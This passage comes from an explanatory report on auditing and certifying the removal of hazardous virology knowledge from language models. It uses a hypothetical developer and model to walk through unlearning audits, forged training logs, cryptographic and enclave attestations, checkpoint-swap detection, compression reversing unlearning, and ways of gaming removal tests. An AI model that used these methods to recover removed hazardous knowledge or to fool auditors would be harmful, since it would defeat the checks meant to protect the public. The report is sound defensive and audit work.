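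Fine-tuning is harder to confine in this way, because the tester has to adjust the attack during testing, and a successful attack creates a new dangerous checkpoint. The practical answer is probably to do the work on site and delete the checkpoint afterwards. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

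### What an audit reveals to the auditor

Even an auditor who only asks questions can learn things that the developer meant to keep private. In June, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, proved this for audits of data deletion. They imagine a developer who carries out only a fraction η of a deletion and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the remaining data. Let α be the chance that the auditor passes an incomplete deletion, and α′ the chance that she fails a complete one. Let β be her advantage over guessing when she tries to tell whether some particular record is still in the training data, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means certainty. For a large dataset, and leaving out small error terms,

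β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′), with κ = |ρ| / (1 − η) · ‖g‖ / ‖G‖.

Here g is the one record's pull on the weights during training, G is the combined pull of all the deleted records, and ρ measures how closely the two pulls line up. The reasoning is that deleted and retained records shape the same weights, so a question that is sensitive to traces of the deleted records will also be sensitive to any retained record that pulled the weights in a similar direction. An accurate audit must therefore leak some information about those retained records.

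When the forget set was at most a tenth of the data, κ was about 0.2 or more for the most exposed records. With both error rates at 5%, β is then at least 0.18, so the auditor would guess correctly at least 59% of the time instead of 50%. Most records had hardly any exposure. Adding noise to the answers doesn't remove the trade-off, because the auditor can ask more questions to compensate. Limiting her to questions that avoid the retained records would require telling her what those records are.

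The proof covers only convex models, which excludes language models. It also assumes that the auditor chooses her questions without a particular record in mind. Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern in small neural networks trained on shopping records and photographs.

Removing hazardous knowledge probably causes the same leak in a weaker form. κ shrinks with the square root of the size of the forget set, so deleting 100 times as many documents cuts it to a tenth, and a virology forget set would be large. But deleting images of a single class exposed the remaining images of that class more, and a virology forget set also covers a single subject. The most exposed records would presumably be other biology papers. Many of those are public, so Pellworth would mainly risk revealing which licensed or private collections it had trained on. Pellworth could reasonably ask for a confidentiality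 agreement, but this risk hardly justifies refusing the audit.

In November, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposed giving the auditor a clear signal of deletion while hiding it from the public. The signal is the average gap between the log-probabilities that the original and unlearned models give each word of an answer. It should be large for deleted data and close to zero for the rest. A training step called GapWiden pushes the gap on deleted data up to 6, which means the original model finds each word, on average, about 400 times as likely as the unlearned model does. Outsiders might notice such odd behaviour, so a second step, GapVeil, controls what customers see. The original model drafts an answer and the system measures the gap. If the gap is too large, the system rejects the draft and tries again without that draft's words.

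On TOFU, with a tenth of the authors deleted, the average score for separating deleted from retained data (1 is perfect) rose from 0.944 to 0.997 across 11 unlearning methods, and recall of the retained authors rose from 63% to 96%. On MUSE's news articles, where deleted and retained texts overlap more, recall of the retained material fell from 57% to 38% because the system rejected too many harmless drafts.

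This mechanism would be a poor choice for hazardous knowledge. The original model, with everything it learned, would still write every answer, and only the rejection step would keep the virology from customers. A thief who took the whole system would get that model too. A wide gap doesn't prove removal either, since a model that merely suppresses its answers can also show one. Tiwary and colleagues designed the system for privacy requests and warn against using it with open weights, where the gap could help someone extract the deleted data.

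Separating the two kinds of access is still useful without GapVeil. Pellworth could show probabilities and activations to the laboratory and only finished text to its customers. This would give the laboratory the signals that reveal leftover knowledge while keeping them from an attacker using the public service.

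## Certifying how knowledge was removed instead of testing the result

All of this access helps the laboratory test a finished model. A certifier could also examine how Pellworth made the model, including which documents the company trained it on and which procedure it used to remove the knowledge. Some researchers think that when the aim is to delete data, auditors can check only the procedure.

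### One model from two datasets

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, start from the way neural networks usually train. At each step the software takes a batch of b examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

w′ = w − η · (1/b) · Σ gᵢ

Here w and w′ are the weights before and after the step, gᵢ is the slope of the loss for example i, and η sets the size of the step. The batch affects the new weights only through the average of the gᵢ, so a different batch with the same average leads to the same new weights.

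Suppose a user asks a developer to delete a record, and the developer has a training log that lists the batch and the weights at every step. An auditor can check the log by rerunning steps and comparing the results, with a small tolerance because different chips round numbers differently. A dishonest developer can replace every logged batch that contained the record with another whose average gradient is nearly the same. The altered log passes the check, doesn't contain the record, and ends with exactly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Where it works, an auditor can't tell from the weights or the log whether the model learned from the record.

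They tried the attack on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each step, they drew random batches from the rest of the data and kept the one that brought the weights closest to the logged ones. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were within about 0.000001 of the logged ones. When they drew only on 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 0.0001. A stricter check might catch this attack. They left language models to future work. They conclude that the only claim a developer can make that others can audit is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. This also applies to certified removal, because its bound is worthless unless the developer ran the algorithm it describes.

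The argument is weaker for knowledge than for records. Whether a model learned from a record can't always be determined from its weights, because different training histories can produce the same weights. But what a user can learn about viruses from Osier-2 depends on its weights, however they were produced, so two models with identical weights are equally dangerous. Forging therefore doesn't make it pointless to test the weights for knowledge, although such testing is difficult.

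Forging the removal of a whole subject would probably also be harder. Thudi and colleagues' proof assumes that the original and substitute data come from the same distribution, which is reasonable for one digit among 60,000, but text without virology has a different distribution from text with it. Pellworth would need thousands of batches of law reports and recipes that move the weights in the same direction as virology papers do. If it succeeded, it would have shown that training on harmless text can produce a model with knowledge of virology, which a regulator would also want to know.

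### A cryptographic proof of deletion

An auditor who certifies the algorithm needs evidence that it ran. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues) describes a five-step cryptographic protocol that provides this evidence for users who want a company to delete their data.

1. The developer and the users agree on three functions, which set up the model, train it and unlearn records. Any random choices come from a fixed seed, so each function has only one correct result.
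2. The developer publishes a commitment, made up of hashes of the model, its training data, the list of deleted records and the algorithm's internal state. Nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hashes, so the developer can't swap the data later.
3. The developer publishes a proof of training. This is a SNARK, a short proof that a computation gave a certain result, which others can check without seeing the data. It shows that the agreed function produced the committed model and that the training data contains no deleted record.
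4. When users request deletions, the developer publishes a similar proof of the update. It shows that the agreed unlearning function produced the new model, and that the records moved from the training data to the deleted list. The developer can add to that list but never take anything off it.
5. Each user gets a proof of absence. The deleted list is a chain in which every hash depends on the one before, and the developer shows the user where the record sits in it. The earlier proofs have established that the deleted list and the training data don't overlap, so a record in the chain cannot be in the training data.

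Later updates need proofs too, which stops the developer from quietly putting a record back.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this on very small models. For a linear regression on 100 records of ten numbers each, proving the training took four and a half minutes, and checking the proof took about a minute and a half. Proving the deletion of ten records took five minutes with retraining and 53 seconds with a method that trains in reverse on the deleted records. The proof of absence took less than a second. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, proving the training took 24 minutes.

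That network has about 50 weights. Suppose Pellworth trained Osier-2 on 600 billion tokens. Using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token or record, training Osier-2 took over a billion billion times as much arithmetic as training that network. If proving time grows in proportion, a proof system a billion times faster would still need about 55,000 years on the same server, although many servers could share the work. This estimate is based on one implementation, and Eisenhofer and colleagues mention newer proof systems for deep networks that could fit into their protocol. Another option is to train inside a secure processor that signs a record of what it computed. The auditor then has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and such processors have had trouble with limited memory and work that needs graphics chips.

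Even if the proof took no resources to produce, it would cover only exact records. Changing one comma in a document changes its hash. The protocol also labels each record with the user who supplied it, so the same text from somebody else counts as a different record. Like certified removal, the proof therefore doesn't cover unlisted copies. That may be acceptable for privacy, but it leaves a gap for hazardous knowledge.

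### Logs and spot checks

A tamper-evident log takes much less computing. Pellworth could publish a hash of each batch and checkpoint during training, so that it can't rewrite the log later, and the laboratory could rerun a random sample of the steps. If Pellworth lied about the data in 150 of 150,000 steps, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Rerunning that sample would take 2% of the original computing.

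The rerun reveals the lie only if the batch in the log produces noticeably different weights, and a well-forged batch wouldn't. Thudi and colleagues also point out that a developer with a locked log could create a new log that forges the old one. A cryptographic proof shows which data went into a computation, but not whether the developer chose that data to imitate something else. They therefore suggest combining such proofs with controls on where the data came from.

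### What an auditor of a filter would check

If a developer filtered its data, the auditor mainly needs to know how much the filter missed. Suppose Pellworth filters the 600 billion tokens for Osier-2's successor, which form 600 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and one document in 10,000 contains practical knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. A filter with 99% recall would miss 600 of those 60,000 documents, or 600,000 tokens.

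It's hard to say how much a model would learn from the 600,000 tokens. They are only about 0.4% of the text O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. But Glarou and Jaggi's largest model with filtering alone needed just 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one. Their models were much smaller, though, the subject was different, and the training on those papers happened all at once instead of being scattered through a long run.

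To measure recall, the laboratory can plant known hazardous documents in the raw data, without telling Pellworth which ones, and count how many get through the filter. It then has to remove those documents before training starts. If the filter catches all 300 planted documents, the laboratory can use the zero-failure formula to claim a recall of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The laboratory can also read a random sample of what the filter kept, but this takes far more work.

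| Filter's recall | Hazardous documents left | Planted documents it must catch without a miss | Kept documents to read for a 95% chance of finding a hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1,200 | 150 | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 600 | 300 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 60 | 3,000 | 30 million |

The planted documents measure recall only for documents like them. A protocol in an unexpected language, or a few hazardous paragraphs in a long and harmless discussion, might get past a filter that caught every planted paper. Reading a random sample could turn up such documents, but they are too rare for this to work well. The laboratory would do better to read the documents that the filter almost rejected, along with those from sources where virology is likely to appear, although this still depends on guessing where the filter goes wrong.

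Filtering for high recall also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had 98% recall but 44% precision, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. If Pellworth's filter likewise removed 8% of the documents, the company would discard 48 million to catch fewer than 60,000 hazardous ones.

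Finally, the auditor has to check that all the training data went through the filter. The hash of the filtered dataset should match the one in the training log. She would also need to know the origin of any text that Pellworth added after filtering, such as instructions for fine-tuning or documents generated by another model. If that model contains knowledge of virology, its output could reintroduce the subject.

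### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Some designs confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can cut out. An auditor can easily confirm from the weights file that this part is gone, but it is harder to show that the rest of the model doesn't also contain the knowledge.

Gradient routing means controlling which weights may learn from which text. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called SGTM, published in December 2025, and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining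 text trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They then fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model.

| How the team removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
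| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM thus resisted recovery as well as the stricter filter did, while the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6%.

Its main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In another experiment, the team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled text has made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

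*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with GRAM, a method with removable modules that Anthropic tried with AE Studio. In a model with 800 million weights, each batch of virology text had a 50% chance of changing the shared weights as well as the virology module, although Anthropic describes GRAM as letting only the module learn from such text. The researchers chose this because the model then learns virology better, though the knowledge is less well separated. An auditor therefore can't infer from a missing module that the remaining weights never learned from virology text.

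Measurements suggest that little of the knowledge remained. When every document was labelled, cutting out a module worked about as well as filtering. When only half of the data was labelled, the cut model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English, so even perfect removal would not bring these figures to zero. GRAM stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. The recovery attempts used only half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

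SGTM and GRAM have to be part of the original training, so they can't help with Osier-2. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, which works on existing models if they are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from those the router uses most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. It trains the new experts on hazardous text and the old ones on ordinary text, then removes the new ones and applies a light round of RMU.

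The table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP for three models. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the team had removed the life-science material.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts cut out | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, with the experts put back for fine-tuning and cut out again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
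| The same, fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Cutting out the experts left most of the knowledge in place, and RMU accounted for much of the further reduction. The paper's headline result, 42.8%, requires having the removed experts during fine-tuning. Pellworth would have them, but someone who downloads the published model would not, so 63.0% is the relevant figure for open weights. The fine-tuning text contained little or no biology, so the model probably recovered this knowledge instead of learning it afresh. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores returned almost exactly to their levels before RMU, so the effect of cutting out the experts seems to have lasted while the effect of RMU wore off.

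Removable parts give an auditor two useful controls. Putting the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which shows that the questions can detect the knowledge when it is there. In Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues also removed the same number of original experts at random, and the score stayed at about 79%, so the drop to 64.3% came from removing those particular experts rather than from general damage. But neither control shows how much knowledge the remaining weights still hold.

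### Using both kinds of evidence

A flawless removal process can still produce a dangerous model, because the model might work out some of the methods from the ordinary biology that a filter keeps, and only a test would reveal that. But passing a test doesn't show whether the knowledge is absent or merely suppressed. It therefore makes sense to check both the process and the result, as drug regulators do when they inspect the manufacturing process and samples of the product.

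Evidence about the process could also let the cautious assessor start out more confident. If an audited filter justified starting out 90% sure instead of 40%, her worst-case chance of a leak after 3,000 clean queries would be 5.1% instead of 39%. Such evidence also helps with attacks that nobody has tried, because no attack can recover text that the model never learned from. An attack might still draw out what the model inferred from other text.

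This would help little with Osier-2, because Pellworth trained it on unfiltered text. A perfect record of the unlearning would prove only which method the company used. If it showed that the method was RMU, which Che and colleagues largely reversed by fine-tuning, the assessor would have a reason to start below 40%.

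## Showing that the certified model is the one in use

Tests and training records both concern one weights file, but Pellworth's customers never see that file. They send a question to an online service and get back text that could have come from the certified checkpoint or from the one Pellworth saved before the unlearning. A certificate therefore has to identify the checkpoint exactly, and somebody has to be able to check that the service runs it.

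### What a hash covers

Osier-2's certificate identifies the weights file by a cryptographic hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, software reads the whole file (about 60 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight) and computes a number with 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same number. Changing the last digit of a single weight flips about half of the 256 digits.

Altering one weight in a model gives an unrelated hash, as does substituting a completely different model or saving the same weights in another file format, so the hash can't show how much two models differ. This sensitivity suits a removal certificate, because a change to a few dozen neurons can bring knowledge back. Pellworth could also hash each layer separately and then hash the list of results. If the final hash stopped matching, the list would show which layers had changed.

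The hash of the weights doesn't cover the rest of the system, including sampling settings such as top-p, which can change how much a model leaks. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) has the provider commit to its number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule along with the weights, and a certificate should cover all of these too.

### Running the audit in an enclave

Next, the hash has to be tied to a running computer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, do this with a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. For Osier-2, their protocol would work like this:

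1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a public and a secret key. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the image.
2. Pellworth and the laboratory check that statement. Pellworth then encrypts the weights with the enclave's key, and the laboratory encrypts its questions and test code, so neither sees the other's material.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
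4. The hardware signs a second statement, which links that result to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the code. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. To serve customers, a new enclave reads the log, loads the weights and stops if their hash is different. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the weights and the test result.

This suits a fixed set of questions better than it suits recovery attempts by fine-tuning.

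The prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with ordinary processors that had no enclave. At the prototype's speed and price, the 3.6 million answers the laboratory would need to bound the leak rate on all 400 questions, at 100 tokens each, would cost about $21,000 and take one machine six years, for a model about a quarter of the size of Osier-2.

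Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which add much less overhead. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the enclave reduced throughput by 2.9% under heavy load and by 15.4% with one request at a time. Osier-2's 60 gigabytes would just fit on one such chip. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several chips, which ruled out larger models.

Everyone has to trust the hardware maker (Amazon, in the prototype) and the published software image. Researchers have broken enclaves before, through side channels, malicious interrupts and memory tampering. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But then a flaw in any one enclave could expose Osier-2's weights or the confidential questions.

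### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference avoids relying on a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and later attaches to a reply a proof that those weights produced it. Checking can take far less work than computing. Suppose someone claims that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. Instead of multiplying them again, the checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

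A(Br) = Cr.

This test needs only three multiplications of a matrix by a vector. In arithmetic with about two billion distinct numbers, a wrong C has a chance of at most about one in two billion of passing. Proof systems for language models use related but more elaborate tests, which also work for a checker who doesn't have the weights.

These proofs used to be impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens. Each proof also reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights. Pellworth could therefore give a few proofs to a laboratory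 but could not hand them out to customers.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released the same month, keeps the weights hidden. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights, and each proof takes about 17 seconds to check. It needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving.

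Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could use such proofs to make sure that a company serves only approved models. This would require a proof for every reply, which would be far too expensive. Spot checks are affordable, but the provider must have to commit to each reply before it learns which ones it must prove. If 10% of replies came from another model, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, and would cost less than $2 at Sable's price. Random checks would rarely catch a provider that switched models only for virology questions, so the laboratory should mostly demand proofs for its own questions on the subject.

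The harder problem is that both systems prove the output of a slightly different model. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve first convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Solberg reports a disagreement rate of 6.8% on one set of texts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in 1,000. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched throughout. To use strict proofs, Pellworth would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and the laboratory would have to certify that version.

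Song avoids the conversion by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. The default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, strict enough to catch a provider that swaps in a smaller model. But Song checks each piece separately, against the inputs it actually received. If Pellworth reversed the unlearning in a few dozen neurons, nearly all the pieces would still be correct and the proof would probably pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes the proof take 6.6 times as much work and probably still wouldn't catch this.

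*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that checks even less, following single paths through the network. Committing to a computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of the same 7-billion-weight model. This method would also usually miss a small change.

### Recognising a model by its replies

An auditor can also look for signs of a different model in ordinary replies. The company TokenRhythm Technologies describes the most recent such test in *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor runs her own copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising it finds each reply:

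z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise expected if the model had chosen the token itself, and σₜ² is the variance. A reply from an honest provider rarely has a z above 3. Because honest providers use different sampling settings, the test first finds the setting that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares this count with the count from honest providers.

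API-TAIL was tested on services that took 10% of their replies from another model. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16 in fees, it caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. TokenRhythm's adaptation of an older method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught nothing when 10% of replies were substituted. API-TAIL also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

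That failure matters for Osier-2 because the checkpoint from before the unlearning is even more closely related to the certified model. Unlearning is designed to leave the model's other answers unchanged, so ordinary prompts may not reveal a swap, but virology questions should. If the old checkpoint answers 250 of the 400 multiple-choice questions correctly and the certified one only guesses, 30 questions are enough to tell them apart with an error rate of about 2%. But Pellworth would see those questions and could train against them later.

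Compressing a model to lower numerical precision can matter a great deal for a removal certificate, but *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit versions of a model as honest. Tests with more access can detect such compression. Song reports that DiFR distinguishes 4-bit from full-precision inference almost perfectly, but the auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed.

### Compression to four bits

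Providers often compress a model before serving it. Compression to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and cuts the memory needed to about a quarter. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put a typical change at around 0.000001 in a model with 8 billion weights, where the smallest gap between levels is about 0.00084. Changes that small would move fewer than one weight in 800 to a different level, so the compressed unlearned model would be almost the same as the compressed original.

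In the May study, the team unlearned the biology part of WMDP from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the model before and after compression. The last column gives the pre-compression score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU too.

| Method | WMDP, full precision | WMDP, 4-bit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
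| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| GU + SimNPO | 23.0% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| LUNAR | 62.1% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| MANSU (the team's own) | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Recovery after compression is smaller and less regular than the paper's text suggests. The text describes a recovery of 6 to 7 points for every gradient-based method, but the largest rise here is 5 points. On a second model, Qwen-3-8B, gradient ascent showed no recovery in biology. SimNPO, which the paper lists as surviving compression, had the largest rise in the main results, from 27.0% to 40.3% on Qwen's cybersecurity questions. So a certifier can't predict how compression will affect a model just by knowing which unlearning method was used.

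MANSU is designed to make changes large enough to survive compression. It finds the ten layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, changes only weights there that matter little for other text, and then enlarges any change smaller than the gap between rounding levels. This guarantees that the altered weights round to different levels than before, but not that the knowledge is gone. The compressed Llama model scored 39%, keeping about 27% of the original's lead over guessing. The compressed Qwen model scored 58.1% and kept about 60% of the lead.

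These figures also cast doubt on one feature of *Attestable Audits*. The prototype's enclave had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues accepted an audit of a compressed version in place of one of the full model, with a signed statement linking the two models' hashes. After MANSU or NPO, the compressed Llama model scored lower than the full one, so such an audit would have made the full model look safer than it was.

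Compression should be less of a problem for a model trained on filtered data, because rounding the weights cannot restore knowledge the model never had.

### Other changes after certification

Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally undo unlearning, though O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held up much better. AE Studio claims in a press release that removal with GRAM also held when simulated attackers retrained the model, but those attempts were small.

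Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. None of the studies described above tested this, but the arithmetic is discouraging. Let θ be the original weights, Δ the change made by unlearning and Γ the change made by somebody who fine-tuned the original for another purpose. The average of the two altered models is

½(θ + Δ) + ½(θ + Γ) = θ + ½Δ + ½Γ.

Only half of the unlearning is left, and the other model may still have all of the removed knowledge.

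Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one. A student trained only on the certified model's replies can't copy knowledge that never appears in them, so distillation might remove knowledge that the certified model only suppressed. However, the student may have started from weights that already contained virology, or learned it from other training text. Those studies did not test distillation either, and the certified model's certificate is weak evidence about the student.

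Search and retrieval leave the weights alone, so the removal itself survives, but the model can now look up what it lacks.

### One release and its descendants

Suppose Osier-2 gets its certificate in March 2027. In April, Pellworth makes a 4-bit version to save money. In May, a chain of veterinary clinics fine-tunes Osier-2 on its own case notes through Pellworth's service, and in June Pellworth launches a research agent that combines the certified weights with web search.

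| Version | Hash of the weights | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on another server, same settings | Same | Nothing; it inherits the certificate |
| 4-bit version | New | A retest |
| The clinics' version, for their own use | New | A shorter retest |
| The clinics' version, sold to others | New | A new certificate |
| Agent with search | Same | A new certificate |
| Merged or distilled model | New | A new certificate |

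A retest checks the same claim on a new file. For the 4-bit version, the laboratory can confirm that the file came from Osier-2 by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. It then has to rerun all the questions and recovery attempts on both the 4-bit version and a reference model compressed in the same way. If Osier-2 had scored 2 points above the reference model and compression widened the gap by 5, the 4-bit version would be 7 points above, exceeding the certificate's limit of 5.

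The certificate already covers customers who fine-tune Osier-2 with up to $10,000 of computing and openly published texts. It doesn't cover the clinics' version, because their case notes are private. A full audit for every customer would cost far too much, but Pellworth could reapply the unlearning to each fine-tuned version and run the questions automatically, under the laboratory's supervision. If the clinics sold their version, a buyer could spend another $10,000 on computing to fine-tune it further. The laboratory never tested an attack that used as much computing as the clinics and the buyer combined, so the new product would need its own certificate.

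The agent is the easiest case to get wrong because its weights pass every identity check. An enclave or a proof would confirm that the certified model wrote the replies, but the laboratory tested Osier-2 without search. The agent therefore needs new tests and a certificate that names the search tool and the hidden prompts as well as the weights.

Pellworth might also compress the clinics' version before serving it. Reapplying the unlearning beforehand wouldn't be enough, because compression rounds the model's weights, which could cancel much of the unlearning. The laboratory has to test the compressed file that the clinics will use.

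## Passing the test without removing the knowledge

If customers or regulators insist on a certificate, Pellworth has a reason to lower the test score whether or not the knowledge is gone. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A low score on 400 virology questions is useful evidence if nobody trained the model with the test in mind, but weaker evidence if a company's sales depend on it.

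Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case. The official American emissions test was run in a laboratory and followed a fixed, published driving cycle. For years Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected the test and ran the full emission controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. About 11 million cars had the software by the time Volkswagen admitted it in 2015.

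Much of what can weaken a removal test is legal, unlike Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and a developer may do it without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Fitting the questions

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looked at 72 papers on unlearning and found that 82% judged success with one set of questions about the material to forget and another about the material to keep. If a benchmark has no held-out questions, developers can tune their methods on the same questions used to evaluate them. The WMDP paper had warned that using only its benchmark "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but *Position* found several papers that used only WMDP.

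Models can also get WMDP questions right without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. When they showed three language models the four options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got the same 405 questions right (32% of the total). The table shows how O'Brien and colleagues' own models did on those questions and on the rest.

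| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered models still scored about 40% on the full test, although they did no better than chance when they couldn't see the options side by side. Models like these therefore seem to score about 40% without knowing the subject, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. The best unlearned checkpoints in Che and colleagues' study scored close to 25%. A model that had lost only the biology should still be able to spot a likely-looking answer, so this score suggests that unlearning also damaged the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different base models.

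The question format can also change which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models showed less hazardous knowledge than their filtered models when the questions had lettered options, but more when the options were removed. Format also mattered when Feng and colleagues attacked unlearned models with an optimised prompt. The attack restored nearly all of the original accuracy when the model had to pick a letter, but very little when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts.

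### Fitting the attacks

A developer can also train against a published list of attacks, as Dingeto did with the concealed-information test. This training is worthwhile because real attackers read the same papers, but the laboratory can't then use those attacks to estimate how well the model would resist others.

### Choosing the measure

A developer with several test results can publish the most flattering one. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues cite a study in which the same model passed one criterion for unlearning and failed another. They warn that providers may report results selectively to look compliant. No rule currently stops them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that the lack of a common standard makes studies hard to compare.

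Some measures fail to detect that a model still states the fact the developer was supposed to remove. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which a model is asked what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, writes her books in. After unlearning, the ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap between the model's answer and the true one, fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of the true answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06. However, the model's reply still contained the correct language, "English".

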